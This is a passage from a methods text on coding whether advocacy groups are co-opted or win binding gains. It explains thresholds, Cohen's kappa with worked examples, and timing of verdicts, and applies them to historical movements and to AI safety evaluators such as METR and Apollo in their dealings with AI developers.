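Coders should count a prevented harm only if the target had committed itself to the plan before the group objected, for example with a vote, a budget line or a published bill. Otherwise any group could claim to have prevented harms that nobody had planned. The proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation meets this condition, because it was already in a budget bill when the US Senate removed it. Coders could record the removal as a prevented harm for a safety group that fought the ban, but they would still need to test whether the group helped bring it about. The removal would not count as a binding constraint, because Congress remained free to try again.

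Secret influence is a particular problem with evaluators, who often work under confidentiality agreements. METR, for example, may have talked a company out of something dangerous without being able to say so. Looking only at outcomes can detect such influence, as Dür notes, but cannot show where it came from. To learn more, a coder can ask the group, then other participants, and compare both accounts with the documents, as Arts and Verschuren do in a method Dür describes. The accounts may conflict, as in European trade policy, where nongovernmental organizations complained that business had all the influence while business lobbyists complained about the power of nongovernmental organizations.

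If the evidence is confidential, the coder should write "not shown" and say why. An evaluator could make a later review easier by dating its private recommendations, leaving sealed copies with a third party, and publishing them once the agreement allows. Outsiders cannot detect a breach of a promise they don't know about, so a secret promise by the target, even one it is keeping, isn't a binding constraint unless some independent body can check it.

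Ranking the demands matters when a group wins only some of them. Dür imagines a group that succeeds on only 20% of its issues, but those are the issues it cares about most. If the riders' association gets two of its nine routes, including the hospital route it had ranked first, "two out of nine" understates what it won. Coders should mark each demand as met, partly met or unmet, and report the result for the highest-ranked demand separately.

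They should also avoid judging a group only by how close the outcome came to its demands. Dür explains that this penalizes groups with extreme positions. The Townsend movement asked for $200 a month, so even if it had doubled a typical pension from $20 to $40, it would have looked less successful than a group that asked for $45 and had no effect. A better measure is how much the group changed the outcome from what would otherwise have happened, though this is harder to estimate.

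### How well two coders agree

Before anyone relies on the codes, two people should independently apply the steps to the same cases. McHugh (2012) explains in *Interrater reliability* that the traditional measure of agreement is the number of cases both people code alike divided by the total. For example, if they code 20 seats, all involving real acceptance, as leading to either gains or co-optation, their agreement is the number of seats they code alike divided by 20.

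| | Second coder: co-optation | Second coder: gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: co-optation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First coder: gains | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 seats, or 70%. But they would sometimes agree even if they coded at random. One of them calls half the seats co-optation and the other calls 40% of them that, so by chance they would both say "co-optation" 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4) and both say "gains" 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6). That makes 50% in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders actually reach:

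κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the Landis and Koch scale, as reproduced in *Femoral fracture classification in the Swedish Fracture Register*, 0.40 is the top of "fair" and "moderate" starts at 0.41. These labels shouldn't matter much, because kappa would have been 0.49 if the first coder had called just one of the four disputed seats in her row a gain.

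Twenty seats are also too few for a precise estimate. The standard error formula in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0 to 0.8, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to very good. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example in which researchers who expect a kappa of 0.7 and want to estimate it to within 0.05 need 784 cases. Nobody has records of 784 comparable seats, so a study of co-optation will have to report a wide interval.

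Kappa can also give odd results when one outcome is rare. Suppose each coder finds two co-opted groups among the 20, with no group in common. They agree on 16 cases (80%), all of them groups that made gains, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11. The low figure is a fair warning here, because the study is meant to identify co-opted groups and the coders don't agree on any.

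The disagreements are often more useful than the kappa for improving the coding rules. If the coders compare notes on the six disputed seats and find that they answered the question about detection differently in five, the rule on detection needs rewriting. They should then test the new rule on fresh cases and also report the kappa from before their discussion. Two coders can agree and still be wrong if they read the same misleading history.

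### The earlier cases at two thresholds

The table applies the procedure to the earlier cases as they stood in early December 2026. Acceptance means acceptance by the target named in the row. "So far" marks a code that is provisional because the events are recent.

| Group and target | Acceptance | Code if any policy change counts | Code if only a binding constraint counts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
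| Colleges and Farm Bureau; TVA | Inclusion | Full response | Co-optation | TVA bought less land, but its board could reverse the policy |
| County fertilizer associations; TVA | Consultation | No code | No code | There is little sign of any demands before the program began |
| Mediation movement; courts | Formal recognition | Full response | Co-optation | Courts adopted mediation, but the new rules mainly bound the centers |
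| Townsend movement; Congress | Consultation | Full response | Co-optation | Congress created pensions and could repeal them |
| Townsend movement; Roosevelt | None | Preemption | Collapse | The pensions were largely his own program, so they limited him little |
| 15 homeless organizations; cities | Varies | Code each separately | Code each separately | Some may have won seats, services or both |
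| Nuclear freeze; Reagan administration | None shown | Preemption | Collapse | Arms talks began, but either side could withdraw from the 1987 treaty |
| Toxic-waste movement; polluting companies | None shown | Preemption | Preemption | The Superfund law makes companies pay, and they cannot opt out |
| SB 53's sponsors; AI developers | None shown | Preemption so far | Preemption so far, for disclosure only | Developers must publish and report, but they set their own safety standards |
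| Fathom; AI developers | None shown | Preemption so far | Collapse so far | California's auditor laws bind auditors, not developers |
| METR; Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 | Consultation | Full response | Co-optation | Anthropic adopted the kind of policy METR proposed, then dropped the pledge to pause |
| METR and Redwood; OpenAI in 2026 | Consultation | Open | Co-optation so far | Work inside OpenAI has only begun, and no evaluator can delay a release |
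| Government AI institutes and the chairs of the EU code | Not applicable | No code | No code | No challenging group sent them |
| AI safety groups; White House accord | None shown | Possible preemption | Open | The accord endorses audits but binds nobody, and it is very recent |

Nine rows have a definite or provisional code in both columns, and seven of them change when the threshold rises. Four change from full response to co-optation, and three from preemption to collapse. Only the toxic-waste movement and SB 53's sponsors keep their codes. The sponsors keep theirs narrowly. SB 53 does not contain the duty to prevent harm that they had sought in SB 1047, and if a coder counted only that demand, their code would also change to collapse.

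In four of the seven rows that change, the main obstacle is that the target (TVA's board, Congress, the Reagan administration or Anthropic) could waive the new policy or withdraw from it. In the rows for mediation and Fathom, the duties fell mainly on someone other than the target. None of these codes depends on detection or penalties, which take up much of the debate about AI audits. Both would matter more if fewer targets had been able to waive the policy or withdraw from it.

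The higher threshold isn't equally fair to all groups. The Townsend movement wanted money for old people, and a monthly pension is worth having even though Congress could abolish it. The mediation movement wanted to provide a better way to settle disputes. For groups like these, the middle level on Amenta and Young's scale, a policy that provides benefits until someone ends it, is a better test. The binding-constraint threshold suits groups that want to restrain a target, so the changed codes for METR and Fathom deserve more attention than those for the Townsend movement.

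Published findings depend just as much on the choice of measure. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* compares two studies of whether the civil rights movement influenced equal employment policy. Burstein counted how many members of Congress sponsored the bills and found no effect of protest. Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect. Both could be right, since protest might lead legislators to write stronger bills without bringing in more sponsors. A study of seats should therefore publish both columns, so readers can see how much its conclusion depends on the threshold.

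The codes overstate the evidence for attribution. The table's best-supported link is between the farm interests and TVA's opposition to rival farm agencies. For METR and Anthropic, a similar policy in the same month justifies only "plausible". The link between the toxic-waste movement's formal role in cleanups and the Superfund law is coded "not shown" because most of that role came after the law.

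### Choosing the dates

A verdict can also depend on when the group is coded. If the NAACP's testimony to Congress counts as consultation, the group would have been coded as co-opted in 1955 and as having won a full response in 1965. Suh gives the reverse example of the educational reforms that French students won in 1968, which vanished soon after their movement faded. An early verdict would have recorded a gain that didn't last.

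Acceptance and gains can also disappear separately. California's pension campaigners lost control of the pension department but kept the higher payments. METR got much closer access to Anthropic months after the company had dropped its pledge to pause. In both cases, a coder who recorded only the latest position would miss what had been lost.

The coder should therefore wait to give a verdict until the target has had at least one full opportunity to make the decision the group cares about. For a transit authority that might be the next annual budget, and for an AI developer the next major release. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI should end in March 2027, so a sensible date would be just after the first major release after that, when a coder can see whether OpenAI acted on an inconvenient finding. An earlier verdict would mostly measure how quickly Apollo can set up its work.

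The review could follow two or three years later, and should go ahead even if the group has dissolved. For SB 53, it would show whether Congress had replaced the law and whether the state had ever fined anyone under it. The coder should keep the original verdict next to the new one to distinguish gains that were later lost from gains that never came.

Fixing both dates in advance also makes the result harder to manipulate. Otherwise, a group that wants to defend its seat could ask for another year, or a critic could end the period just before a law passes. If a coder has to move a date, perhaps because a developer postpones its release, she should say so and also report the code for the original date.
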